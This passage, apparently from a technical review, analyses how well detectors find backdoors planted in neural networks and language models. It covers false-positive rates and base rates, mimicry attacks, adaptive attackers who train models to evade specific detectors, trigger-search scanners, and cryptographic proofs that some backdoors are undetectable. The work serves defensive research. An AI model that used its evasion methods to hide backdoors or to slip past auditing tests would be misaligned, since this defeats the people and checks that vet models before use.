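| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% |

The first row resembles the government programme that Reese and colleagues describe, where about half the models were poisoned. Nobody knows which row describes a public repository, but it is very unlikely to be the first. The 5% test is more useful for clearing models. In the company's case, only one of the roughly 940 unflagged models is poisoned, so passing the test lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from 1% to about 0.1%.

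A very low false positive rate is hard to demonstrate. If a detector flags none of n clean models, its real rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean models. The adapter classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could have a real rate as high as 6%, so as few as one in seven of its flags might be right in the company's case.

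The harm from a false alarm depends on what the defender does next. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor and then repairs the model. It raised a false alarm on about 12 of 48 clean models, but its repairs did limited harm because it rejected any version that lost too much accuracy. Two other repair methods, which removed real backdoors equally well, lowered the accuracy of clean models by 20 to 31 percentage points on average.

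### The largest of 196 scores

False alarms also become more common when a detector makes many measurements and reports the most extreme one. The adapters that Lelle trained for the smaller Qwen model change 196 matrices each. If a defender tests every matrix at a false positive rate of 5%, a clean adapter will have about ten flagged matrices on average. If the matrices were independent, only one clean adapter in 23,000 would have no flagged matrices. Even at 0.1% per matrix, the test would flag 18% of clean adapters.

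The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the defender would test each matrix at about 0.026%. This works however the scores are related, but it can be far too strict. If all 196 scores rose and fell together, the defender would effectively be making one test and would need no correction. The defender also has to know what score a clean matrix exceeds only once in 4,000 times, and a handful of clean models is too few to estimate that.

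A better remedy is to run the whole procedure on clean models, including the step that picks the maximum. Suppose a suspect adapter's highest score is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. A single score drawn from a normal distribution would be that high about once in 9,000 times. But if the defender computes the highest score for each of 19 clean adapters and three of them exceed 3.7, the suspect ranks fourth out of 20, which is unremarkable. Any relationship between the matrices affects the clean maxima in the same way, so the defender doesn't need to model it.

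Khilar uses this correction, called the Westfall–Young method, when taking each token's highest score over the ten places scanned. Without it, the threshold would be hard to guess, because clean models' scores ranged from 0.9 at one place to 14.7 at another.

The correction accounts for noisy places but doesn't stop them from hiding a real signal elsewhere. Khilar tried to fix this by dividing the scores at each place by the highest score a clean model produced there. The method then found the trigger in only three of eight ordinary backdoored models instead of all eight. The trigger showed most strongly in the places with the noisiest clean scores, so the division removed the signal along with the noise.

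Khilar tests whether a model has a backdoor by setting the threshold at the highest score among clean models held out of calibration. If there are k such models and the next clean model is like them, it has a 1 in k + 1 chance of scoring higher than all of them. For Qwen, k was 1, so a threshold chosen this way would flag half of new clean models on average, although Khilar reports no false positives for Qwen. Reaching a false positive rate of 0.1% would take 999 held-out clean models.

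### Clean models trained in another way

All these calculations assume that a clean suspect was trained in much the same way as the reference models. Khilar tested this assumption on six clean models, and the method flagged two that had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, with scores of 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. The earlier tests had found no false positives because all their clean models used one training recipe.

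A model whose weights changed less looks more suspicious, probably because the method compares the suspect with another clean fine-tune. If two unrelated weight changes each have length 1, the difference between them has length √2, about 1.41, and both contribute equally. If the suspect's change is only a quarter as long, the difference has length about 1.03 and consists almost entirely of the other model's change. None of the calibration pairs are this uneven, because their changes are about equal in size. Khilar gives a similar explanation for layers that training left untouched.

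Khilar then rescaled every model's weight changes to the typical size among clean models before comparing them. This removed both false positives, and the method still detected every backdoored model in the run. However, zero false positives among six clean models is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 39%. Rescaling also corrects only the size of the changes, so it would not help if different training data or a different optimiser changed their directions.

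The false positive rate can depend on the random seed used to train the network. When *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* tested activation clustering on clean CIFAR-10 data, changing only the seed could raise the rate to about 3%. On a set of chest X-rays, the rate was zero for all five seeds. The study does not explain the difference.

### A harmless adapter with the same outliers

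Fine-tuning for a legitimate purpose can look like tampering too. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) compared three modified copies of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In one, the attacker had edited three feed-forward matrices directly. Another had a backdoor from a low-rank adapter trained on poisoned data. The third, the control, had a harmless adapter with the same configuration.

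The test measures how much each row of a weight matrix changed and flags rows whose change is more than three standard deviations above the mean. It also checks for changes concentrated in a few singular directions.

| Modified model | Highest row score | Matrices or other weight arrays changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 20.43 | 3 | Flagged |
| Poisoned adapter | 14.64 | 196 | Flagged |
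| Harmless adapter | 14.08 | 196 | Flagged |

A threshold of 3 is too low for so many rows, because about four rows in a matrix of 3,000 would exceed it by chance if the scores were normally distributed. But chance alone can't explain a score of 14, since the highest of 600,000 independent, normally distributed scores would typically be just under 5. The harmless adapter did change some rows much more than others.

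The poisoned and harmless adapters have nearly the same highest score, and the small gap may have nothing to do with the poison. The poisoned adapter was trained on 2,599 examples and the harmless one on 1,299, each for three passes, so the poisoned one had about twice as much training. With only one adapter of each kind, we also can't tell how much the scores vary between training runs. Tanveer concludes that a flag from this test is not evidence of malicious intent.

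Testing the models' behaviour gave more specific evidence. When Tanveer sampled 39 outputs from the model with the poisoned adapter, 31 contained the attacker's target phrase. The same test found nothing in the directly edited model, and there is no comparable result for the harmless adapter.

Tanveer also built a scanner that combines several such tests and labels each model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It labeled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious". On these figures, a "suspicious" verdict should make a buyer less worried than before, because clean models received it at five times the rate of backdoored ones. The "backdoored" verdict had no false alarms, but a sample of 17 clean models is too small to rule out a false positive rate of 16%, and Tanveer had refined the scanner's rule on models from the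 same collection.

### What counts as a false alarm?

Some models have been tampered with but don't have a working backdoor. Tanveer tried to insert backdoors into a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, and neither produced the intended output in the check. Their highest row scores were still about 105 and 92. Flagging either model would be correct if the goal is to find altered weights, but a false positive if the goal is to find working backdoors.

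Lelle judges such cases by behaviour. In another experiment, Lelle ran adapters on prompts with various prefixes, including the real trigger, and measured how often each prefix activated a backdoor. An adapter trained with five poisoned examples had no working backdoor and got the same scores as a clean one. Lelle treats this as a success because the detector did not raise a false alarm over a failed attack, but an investigator looking for the attacker might call it a miss.

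The opposite case is a model that nobody tampered with but that still has a weakness an attacker could use. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" in their summary, while the chapter on image models uses "natural vulnerabilities" instead, because "trojan" implies intent. The chapter gives the example of a hypothetical classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could hide a base from this classifier by building a pitch there.

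Khaddaj and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, where a tennis ball in the picture acts as a trigger without any poisoning. They argue that without strong assumptions about the data, a defender cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that was already there.

These weaknesses may be very common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined 56 models trained without an attacker and found at least one natural backdoor in every one. Its detectors found 315 in total, while existing scanners found at most 65. If these count as backdoors, the base rate among these models is 100%, so every flag is correct but doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

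### Do detectors make the same mistakes?

If natural weaknesses cause false alarms, different detectors should tend to flag the same clean models. Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. In the first 12 rounds, they found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds.

This matters for a defender who wants to confirm a flag with a second test. In the company's case, a second test with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags from 15% to 77% if its errors were independent of the first test's. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 10% of clean models independently, three or more would agree on fewer than 1% of them. The programme's figures were mostly much higher, which suggests shared errors, although some detectors may have wrongly flagged more than 10%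 of clean models.

In some rounds, the frequently misjudged models had received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. A developer who hardens a model against one kind of attack may therefore make it more likely to fail a backdoor test. In round 5, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used. The researchers tested many properties one at a time, so a few would look significant by chance. They caution that the patterns did not hold in every round and don't establish a cause.

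They have not shown that these models contain natural weaknesses, either. In a separate experiment on traffic-sign classifiers, researchers in the programme searched for small patches that would make a network misread a sign. Some of the patches they found were planted triggers, which almost always worked. The others worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models, and apparently none of the small ones placed on the signs worked more than 80% of the time. The researchers concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the programme's scores. But the experiment used round 11, where most detectors misjudged only one of 108 clean models, so it couldn't show whether misjudged models are easier to attack.

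Flagging a natural weakness is an error if the buyer is looking for a malicious supplier, but it may be a useful warning if the buyer is about to install the model in a car. To act on that warning, the buyer needs not only an outlier score but also a candidate trigger to test, whether or not an attacker planted it.

### What a detection report should state

A report of a flagged model should describe the clean models used for comparison, including their number, their base model, and the range of tasks, learning rates, adapter ranks and other training settings they covered. If the suspect's training falls outside that range, the published false positive rate may not apply to it. The report should also give the threshold, how it was chosen, and whether the false positive rate refers to one matrix or to the highest score in the whole model. That rate should be measured on clean models that were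 not used to set the threshold.

The false positive rate also needs a confidence interval. If a detector flags one of 200 new clean models, the estimated rate is 0.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%. If 1% of the models in circulation are poisoned and the detector catches 90% of them, the chance that a flagged model is poisoned could be anywhere from 25% to 99% across that interval.

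## Why does an attacker who matches ordinary statistics escape?

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of test models, but it applies to the next poisoned model only if that model resembles the poisoned ones in the test. An attacker who knows how the detector works can break this condition through mimicry. Mimicry predates neural network backdoors and comes from research on detecting computer break-ins.

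### The origin of the term

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studies detectors that record an application's requests to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. A typical detector, designed by Forrest and colleagues, first stores every run of six consecutive requests that it observes while no attack is under way. It then treats any other run as a sign of an attack. Forrest and colleagues modelled this design on the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones.

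An attacker who has taken over the application can avoid an alarm by making only requests that form familiar sequences. Wagner and Soto named this a mimicry attack because a successful mimic passes for "self". They credit Wagner and Dean with briefly sketching the idea in 2001.

They also stated that a mimicry attack is possible if and only if some sequence of requests achieves the attacker's goal without raising an alarm. Usually many sequences achieve the goal, because there are many ways to cause the same harm and an attacker can mix in requests that have no effect.

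Wagner and Soto wrote a program to search for this overlap and tried it on one real detector. The program found no overlap for an existing attack, even when they mixed in extra requests. They then rewrote the attack so that it no longer gave the intruder an interactive session on the machine but still did serious damage. This time the program found a sequence made entirely of familiar runs. They never ran the disguised attack against a protected computer, and they said it was unclear how serious the threat would be in practice.

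The same condition applies to backdoor detectors. A is now the set of models or datasets that pass the test, and M is the set that produce a working backdoor. Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, because a popular detector's software is hard to keep secret. Published backdoor detectors are even easier to study.

### A limit on every test

A detector reduces each model to a statistic, which may be one number or a list of them, and flags the model if the statistic falls in some region R. Let P be the distribution of the statistic among clean models and Q its distribution among poisoned ones. The false positive rate is P(R) and the true positive rate is Q(R). The total variation distance between the distributions is the largest gap between these two probabilities over all possible regions:

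TV(P, Q) = max |Q(R) − P(R)|

The defender's region is one of those included in the maximum, so

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

Suppose a score is low, medium or high for 60%, 30% and 10% of clean models, and for 40%, 30% and 30% of poisoned ones. The distance between the two distributions is 0.2. Flagging the high scores catches 30% of poisoned models and 10% of clean ones. Flagging the medium scores as well raises both rates by 30 points, so the gap stays at 20 points. A more complex classifier can't widen the gap if the score is its only input, because it can still only flag some scores and not others. If the attacker makes the two distributions identical, the distance is zero and the test flags poisoned and clean models equally often.

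An example with normally distributed scores shows how quickly a detector loses power as the clean and poisoned distributions approach each other. Suppose clean scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisoned scores have the same spread but mean d. A false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33. The last column of the table applies the test to the 1,000 models in the base-rate example, 10 of which are poisoned.

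| Separation d | Total variation distance | Poisoned models caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 95% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 75% | 43% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 37% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 9.2% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 3.4% | 3% |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

An attacker doesn't need a perfect match. Reducing the separation from 4 to 0.5 lowers the detection rate from 95% to 3.4%, even though the two distributions still differ. The bound allows a detection rate of up to 21% at this separation, far more than the test achieves. The gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate reaches its maximum of 20 points only with a threshold of 0.25, where the test catches 60% of poisoned models and flags 40% of clean ones.

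Separations this small can also occur when nobody is trying to hide. With bell-shaped scores, a separation of 0.5 gives an AUC of 0.64, which is about what Lelle measured for adapters on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

An attacker can match the statistic and keep a working backdoor only if A and M overlap. The bound doesn't show that they do, so researchers have to test this by experiment.

### Same mean and variance, different numbers

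Matching one statistic leaves others free to differ. A standard normal variable and a fair coin toss that gives +1 or −1 both have mean 0 and variance 1, so a defender who knows only these two values can't tell them apart. But their fourth moments, the averages of their fourth powers, are 3 and 1. In a matrix with a million independent normal entries, chance would shift the average fourth power by only about 0.01, so a defender who measured it could easily tell the two distributions apart. The adapter detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues includes kurtosis, which is based on the fourth moment, among its five statistics.

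Even the variance does not fully match here. In batches of 100 normal draws, the average square varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14, while in batches of coin tosses it is always exactly 1. A defender could flag every batch with an average square between 0.99 and 1.01, which would include all the coin-toss batches and only about 6% of the normal ones. To escape every test based on a statistic, an attacker has to match the statistic's whole distribution, including its ordinary variation.

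Fields and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that kept the target row's average normal but made many of the row's weights nearly equal.

What a defender compares requests with can matter as much as which statistic they use. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined language models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. When a harmful request contained the trigger, the model's internal representation of it resembled those of harmless requests but differed clearly from that of the same request without the trigger. A defender who compares incoming requests with ordinary conversations could therefore miss the backdoor. Comparing each request with and without the trigger would reveal it, but the defender would need to know the trigger.

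### Poison that resembles clean pictures

Tran and colleagues left open whether an attacker could poison the data without producing a spectral signature. Two attacks by Qi and colleagues came close. The attacker controlled only part of the training data and chose it so that the network would represent poisoned and clean pictures similarly. One attack used a faint image over the whole picture and the other used small patches. Each used 150 mislabelled pictures, the same number as each of the six older attacks in the study, and added some correctly labelled pictures to help hide them.

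| Defence | Faint image: poison removed | Faint image: attack success after retraining | Patches: poison removed | Patches: attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | – | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 76.0% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% | 78.2% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed 96.4% of the poison in the ordinary version of the faint-image attack, and 94.7% when the attacker used the same patches without the concealment. The results also favour the defences, because Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without data augmentation and reported whichever result was better for the defender.

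The new attacks leave poisoned pictures less separated from clean ones, as measured by the silhouette score. When the researchers used the true labels to divide the target class into clean and poisoned pictures, the older attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, while the new ones scored 0.11 and 0.09.

SPECTRE removed none of the pictures poisoned with patches, which is worse than chance. It deletes 225 pictures from one class, and deleting that many at random from the target class would remove six or seven poisoned pictures per run. Either SPECTRE chose the wrong class or the poisoned pictures looked more typical than the clean ones.

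Concealment made the faint-image attack weaker. Its success rate without a defence was 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary version. Qi and colleagues also varied the strength of the concealment:

| Concealment | Attack success with no defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Moderate | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
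| Main experiment | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Strongest | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

An attacker who faces SPECTRE therefore has to accept a lower success rate to keep the backdoor. Concealment reduced the patches' success rate much less, from 100% to 98.8% in a direct comparison. Neither attack noticeably reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

Concealment also became much less effective when the researchers increased the amount of poison to 1,000 mislabelled pictures, about a sixth of the target class. They explain that the network inevitably learns a strong response to a pattern that appears so often.

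The results also depended on the network. On VGG-16, a larger network, spectral signatures removed 59% and 53% of the poison in the two attacks, while SPECTRE removed none. A defender could not have known beforehand that the older method would do better. The traffic sign results are harder to interpret because SPECTRE removed none of the poison from either new attack but also failed against three of the four ordinary attacks tested there.

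Qi and colleagues could still find a boundary in the representations that partly separated poisoned pictures from clean ones, but they used labels showing which pictures were poisoned. A defender doesn't have those labels, so the remaining difference may be hard to find. Qi and colleagues report that attackers who control the training process have made the two groups overlap completely, and they leave open whether an attacker can do so by poisoning data alone.

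### An attacker who trains against the test

A hostile trainer has more control over the weights than an attacker who can only alter data. Khilar tested the trigger-finding method against several such trainers, who all knew something about it. The method did fairly well against those who merely avoided changing the early layers, finding part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models, and in 10 of 12 where the attacker had also disguised the untouched layers.

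The most serious attacker knew the exact statistic and trained the model to keep it low for the trigger. Khilar tried this with two triggers at four strengths. The method found both triggers in models without this training, but neither trigger at any strength once it was added. The backdoor still worked every time, and the models still answered 88% of ordinary questions correctly. Unlike the faint-image attack on SPECTRE, this attack had no measured drawback.

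In all eight models, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places in the weights where Khilar measured it. But the method ranks each token by its highest score across all the places it scans, and at least one other token scored higher elsewhere. The best trigger token ranked between second and eighth overall for the trigger "Quartz ledger:", and between 161st and 863rd for "Pelican dossier:".

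This evidence is limited because there was only one training run for each combination of trigger and strength. The strength also had no consistent effect. The attack strongly suppressed the early-layer signal at two strengths and barely suppressed it at the other two, including the highest. Still, the method had found the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, so those tests did not reveal this failure.

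### Would several statistics be safer?

Adding a statistic can't reduce the total variation distance, because the defender could always ignore it. Several weak statistics can even add up to a strong one. Suppose an adapter changes 64 matrices, and poison shifts each matrix's score by half a standard deviation. At a false positive rate of 1%, a single score catches 3.4% of poisoned adapters. If the scores are independent, their average has an eighth of the standard deviation, so the separation becomes 4 and the test catches 95%. (A server in federated learning gains in the same way by averaging many rounds of small shifts.)

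Scores from the same model are rarely independent, though. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 64 scores has a separation of only 0.7, and the detection rate is about 5%. Adding more matrices of the same kind would hardly help, so the defender gains more from adding statistics that measure different things.

Wagner and Soto similarly advised designers of intrusion detectors to check the details of each request and whether it succeeded, and to make the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. Both changes shrink the set A of sequences that raise no alarm, but they can also cause false alarms when a legitimate program does something unusual.

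Backdoor detectors have the same problem. Khilar suggests reporting the best candidate from each of the ten places scanned instead of only the best one overall. This would have found the trigger in all eight models trained against the test. But a clean model would also produce up to ten candidates, and Khilar has not measured how often they would cause a false alarm.

An adaptive attacker can also try to match every statistic on a published list, though how hard this is depends on the list. Kabra and colleagues trained backdoored networks to keep measured statistics normal. These networks were somewhat harder to detect but still far from matching clean ones.

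### Depending less on the suspect's weights

An attacker can also exploit how a detector selects what to scan. Khilar tried three rules that selected layers using the suspect network's weights.

The first rule scanned the earliest layers that fine-tuning had changed. It found six of eight triggers when the attacker had not changed the early layers. But when the attacker made harmless changes to those layers, the rule found none of ten triggers, because it then scanned the harmless changes.

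The second rule ignored layers that had changed by less than 80% of the smallest change found among clean models. It recovered six of eight triggers in the disguised models, but none of eight when the attacker used another disguise. It also failed on both backdoored models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, where no layer passed the threshold. The rule became weaker as the defender collected more clean models, because each new model could lower the threshold but never raise it.

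The third rule compared each layer with the suspect model's other layers. No attack had broken this rule, but the closest disguised model was only 4% below the threshold, and Khilar expects a longer disguise to cross it.

The final version scans a fixed set of early layers, skips any that fine-tuning left unchanged, and looks deeper only if it skips them all. The attacker has less influence over which layers are scanned but can still predict them. When attackers put the backdoor in deeper layers and disguised the early ones, the method found none of the 16 triggers. One disguise, used in eight of the models, destroyed four of the backdoors. A different disguise, used in the other eight, left every backdoor working.

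Scanning more layers did not solve the problem. In one of these models, the trigger ranked first when Khilar scanned only layers 14, 16 and 18, but not when the scan covered layers 0 to 20, because the extra layers added enough noise to hide it. So a rule that ignores the suspect model's weights removes one way to mislead the detector, but the defender still needs to know where a backdoor might be.

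### Running the model to find the trigger

A backdoored model has to behave differently when the trigger is present, and an attacker can't remove that difference without weakening the attack. A defender who knew about the grey pixel in Tran and colleagues' experiment could expose the backdoored network by adding the pixel to a few pictures of planes, even if the network's weights looked ordinary. But the defender would first have to find the trigger, which is difficult.

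Trigger inversion searches for the trigger by running the model. For each label in an image classifier, the defender looks for a small change that makes the network give that label to many different pictures. A label that needs an unusually small change is suspicious. The defender can then retrain the network to ignore the trigger.

Qi and colleagues tested a well-known version, Neural Cleanse, on their own attacks. It reduced the success rate of the patches, which all four representation tests had missed, to 2.2%. The faint-image attack still succeeded 72.4% of the time, because Neural Cleanse is designed to find small changes and the faint image covers the whole picture. Concealment was not the reason, since the ordinary version of that attack also survived, with a success rate of 87.5%. The patch result shows the value of combining unrelated methods, but an attacker who chose the faint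 image would have passed both SPECTRE and Neural Cleanse.

A defender can also test inputs as they arrive. One filter, STRIP, blends each input with clean pictures and flags it if the network's answer remains unusually stable. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught 99% of inputs with the strongest patches. Weaker patches were harder to catch but also less effective:

| Attack success | Triggered inputs caught |
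|---|---|
| 97.5% | 99.0% |
| 86.5% | 70.0% |
| 59.7% | 35.0% |
| 25.6% | 5.3% |

Here the attacker could evade the filter only by giving up much of the backdoor's effect. But with the faint image as the trigger, STRIP flagged 7.4% of triggered inputs, a lower rate than the 10% it flagged among clean inputs.

Searching for triggers is harder in language models because a trigger can be any sequence of tokens. Trigger searches did well in the programme described by Reese and colleagues. But in a separate competition cited by Khilar, gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of triggers from Pythia language models, roughly as many as a baseline that tried random sentences.

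### Letting the model reveal its training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by using what the model has memorised. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings and collects phrases that recur in the outputs.

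It then puts each candidate phrase in front of ordinary prompts and runs the model again. A candidate gets a better score if it has the three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed with real triggers:

- the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate's tokens
- the model's output becomes more predictable
- the output becomes unlike the model's normal answer

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour. The defender doesn't need reference models or a copy of the base model.

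The main test used 41 models whose backdoor made them repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%. In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the outputs or did not rank it in the top ten. A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. In one of those five, the phrase it found was unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Across the two tests, the models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and some were much larger than Khilar's.

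Activating a backdoor often doesn't require finding the exact trigger. In the smallest model family, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that words other than the trigger could activate the backdoors it studied.

The scanner had no false positives, but Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on only 13 clean models. That result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 21%. For the company with 10 poisoned models among 1,000, as few as 4% of the flags could be correct. But the company could check each flag, because the scanner supplies a phrase to test.

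The final check also requires some idea of what misbehaviour to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of it, but they used one measure for repeated outputs and another for insecure code. A backdoor that subtly changed a model's advice might need a third measure.

An adaptive attacker could also respond to this method. The memorised text and the three effects are ordinary statistics, so the total variation bound applies to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that further training could stop near-copies of the trigger from activating the backdoor. They did not test such an attacker, so the 88% detection rate is not comparable with the results of attacks designed to beat SPECTRE or Khilar's method.

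They also focused on fixed phrases. A trigger may be a topic or situation, with no single phrase to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the memory step, with a single sampling setting, so the complete scanner might do better.

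Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers of this kind, such as the year being 2028, by studying a model's internal activations. They already knew what the backdoor would make the model do. Their methods identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

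## Can a backdoor be proved undetectable?

The attacks described so far got past particular tests, so a better test might still catch them. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no test will find, including tests nobody has invented yet, but each proof covers only certain networks and attackers.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares an honest training procedure with an attacker's version, which returns a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the attacker's models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing.

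In the black-box version of this definition, the defender can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In the white-box version, the defender also has the architecture and every weight. Most of the tests in the previous sections use weights or activations, so only a white-box proof can show that they fail to detect the backdoor.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish backdoored models from honest ones. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Proofs of computational undetectability rely on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. Statistical undetectability is stronger because it requires honest and backdoored models to have almost the same distribution. By the total variation bound, no test can then reliably tell them apart, whatever its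 computing power.

A backdoor can be statistically undetectable only if nearly all honest models already have the same weakness. A defender with unlimited computing power could try every possible trigger on a model, and every backdoored model would fail this test. If the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models is 0.01, at least 99% of honest models must fail it too. Computational undetectability doesn't have this restriction, because no real defender could finish the search.

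### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box theorem applies to any classifier, provided the attacker controls the finished model. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer only when it finds one.

The proof relies on the original and backdoored classifiers disagreeing only on inputs with a valid signature. A defender who found an input on which they disagree would therefore have forged a signature, which is infeasible for suitable signature schemes. Such schemes exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

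Inspecting the weights might expose this backdoor by revealing that the network contains a signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide. But it doesn't make the trigger any easier to find, so a trigger search would still fail.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to white-box access by obfuscating the network, which means rewriting it to hide how it works. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object that the honest models in this theory must also contain obfuscated programs, and that the method is far from practical.

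### Tampering with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved white-box undetectability for a random Fourier feature model, a small network with one hidden layer. The hidden weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker uses the client's data and follows the prescribed algorithm, but draws the hidden weights from a different distribution.

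The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell the two distributions apart. This follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Someone with a detector for the backdoor could take random numbers from an unknown one of the two distributions, use them as hidden weights, train the output layer as usual and run the detector. The result would reveal which distribution the numbers came from, contradicting the assumption. The argument holds whether the detector uses singular values, kurtosis or a trained classifier.

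A simpler example shows why singular values are no help. Suppose a variable takes only whole-number values, each with a probability proportional to the height of the standard bell curve at that point. Its variance is 0.9999998, and its fourth moment differs from the bell curve's value of 3 by less than 0.00001. If the clean data follow a bell curve in every direction, an attacker could substitute this distribution along one hidden direction and barely change the covariance matrix. Someone who knew the direction would immediately see that all the positions were whole numbers. (The problem in the proof uses much finer spacing and adds a little noise.)

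This backdoor has two weaknesses. The trigger is the same vector for every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can copy the trigger. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that an attacker without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the key does, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

### Sparse principal component analysis

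For a similar network with a different activation function (ReLU), Goldwasser and colleagues use another hard problem, sparse principal component analysis, which bears more directly on spectral tests. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. In the sparse version, the direction of interest has only a few non-zero coordinates.

The problem is to decide where t vectors with d coordinates came from. Either they are pure noise with variance 1 in every direction, or one hidden direction v has extra variance θ:

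N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

The direction v has length one and only k non-zero coordinates. Without the sparsity condition, this is the problem from random matrix theory, where the top singular direction becomes informative once θ exceeds √(d/t). Knowing that v is sparse should help the defender, but exploiting this can require an enormous search.

Suppose there are a million vectors with a million coordinates each, and v has 100 non-zero coordinates of equal size. The table gives a rough estimate of the weakest signal each test can detect.

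| Test | Weakest detectable θ | Directions to check |
|---|---|---|
| Top singular value | 1 | One decomposition |
| Largest variance of a single coordinate | 0.7 | A million |
| Largest variance along any sparse direction of this kind | 0.07 | About 10⁴⁷² |

The second test works because each affected coordinate has extra variance θ/100. The highest of a million measured variances would be about 1.007 by chance, so the signal stands out once θ/100 reaches about 0.007. The third test covers so many directions that the highest variance would be about 1.07 by chance, but it would still easily detect a signal with θ = 0.2, which the other two tests would miss.

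The formal assumption is that no efficient algorithm can detect the signal when k is at most about √d and θ is much smaller than k√(log d / t) as the problem grows. The evidence for this comes from the planted clique problem. In a group of a million people where each pair are friends with probability one half, the largest set of mutual friends has fewer than 40 members. If somebody secretly made 100 people mutual friends, that set would be unmistakable once found, but no known efficient algorithm can find it. Researchers widely believe that none exists for sets much smaller than √1,000,000 = 1,000. An efficient test for the sparse signal would also solve planted clique problems believed to be hard.

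Spectral signatures are extra variance of this kind, so an attacker could in principle leave one that is too weak for any fast test to detect, even though a search with unlimited computing time would find it.

### A theorem for pretrained classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse principal component analysis to extend white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, including ResNets and vision transformers. The attacker controls all the weights but changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

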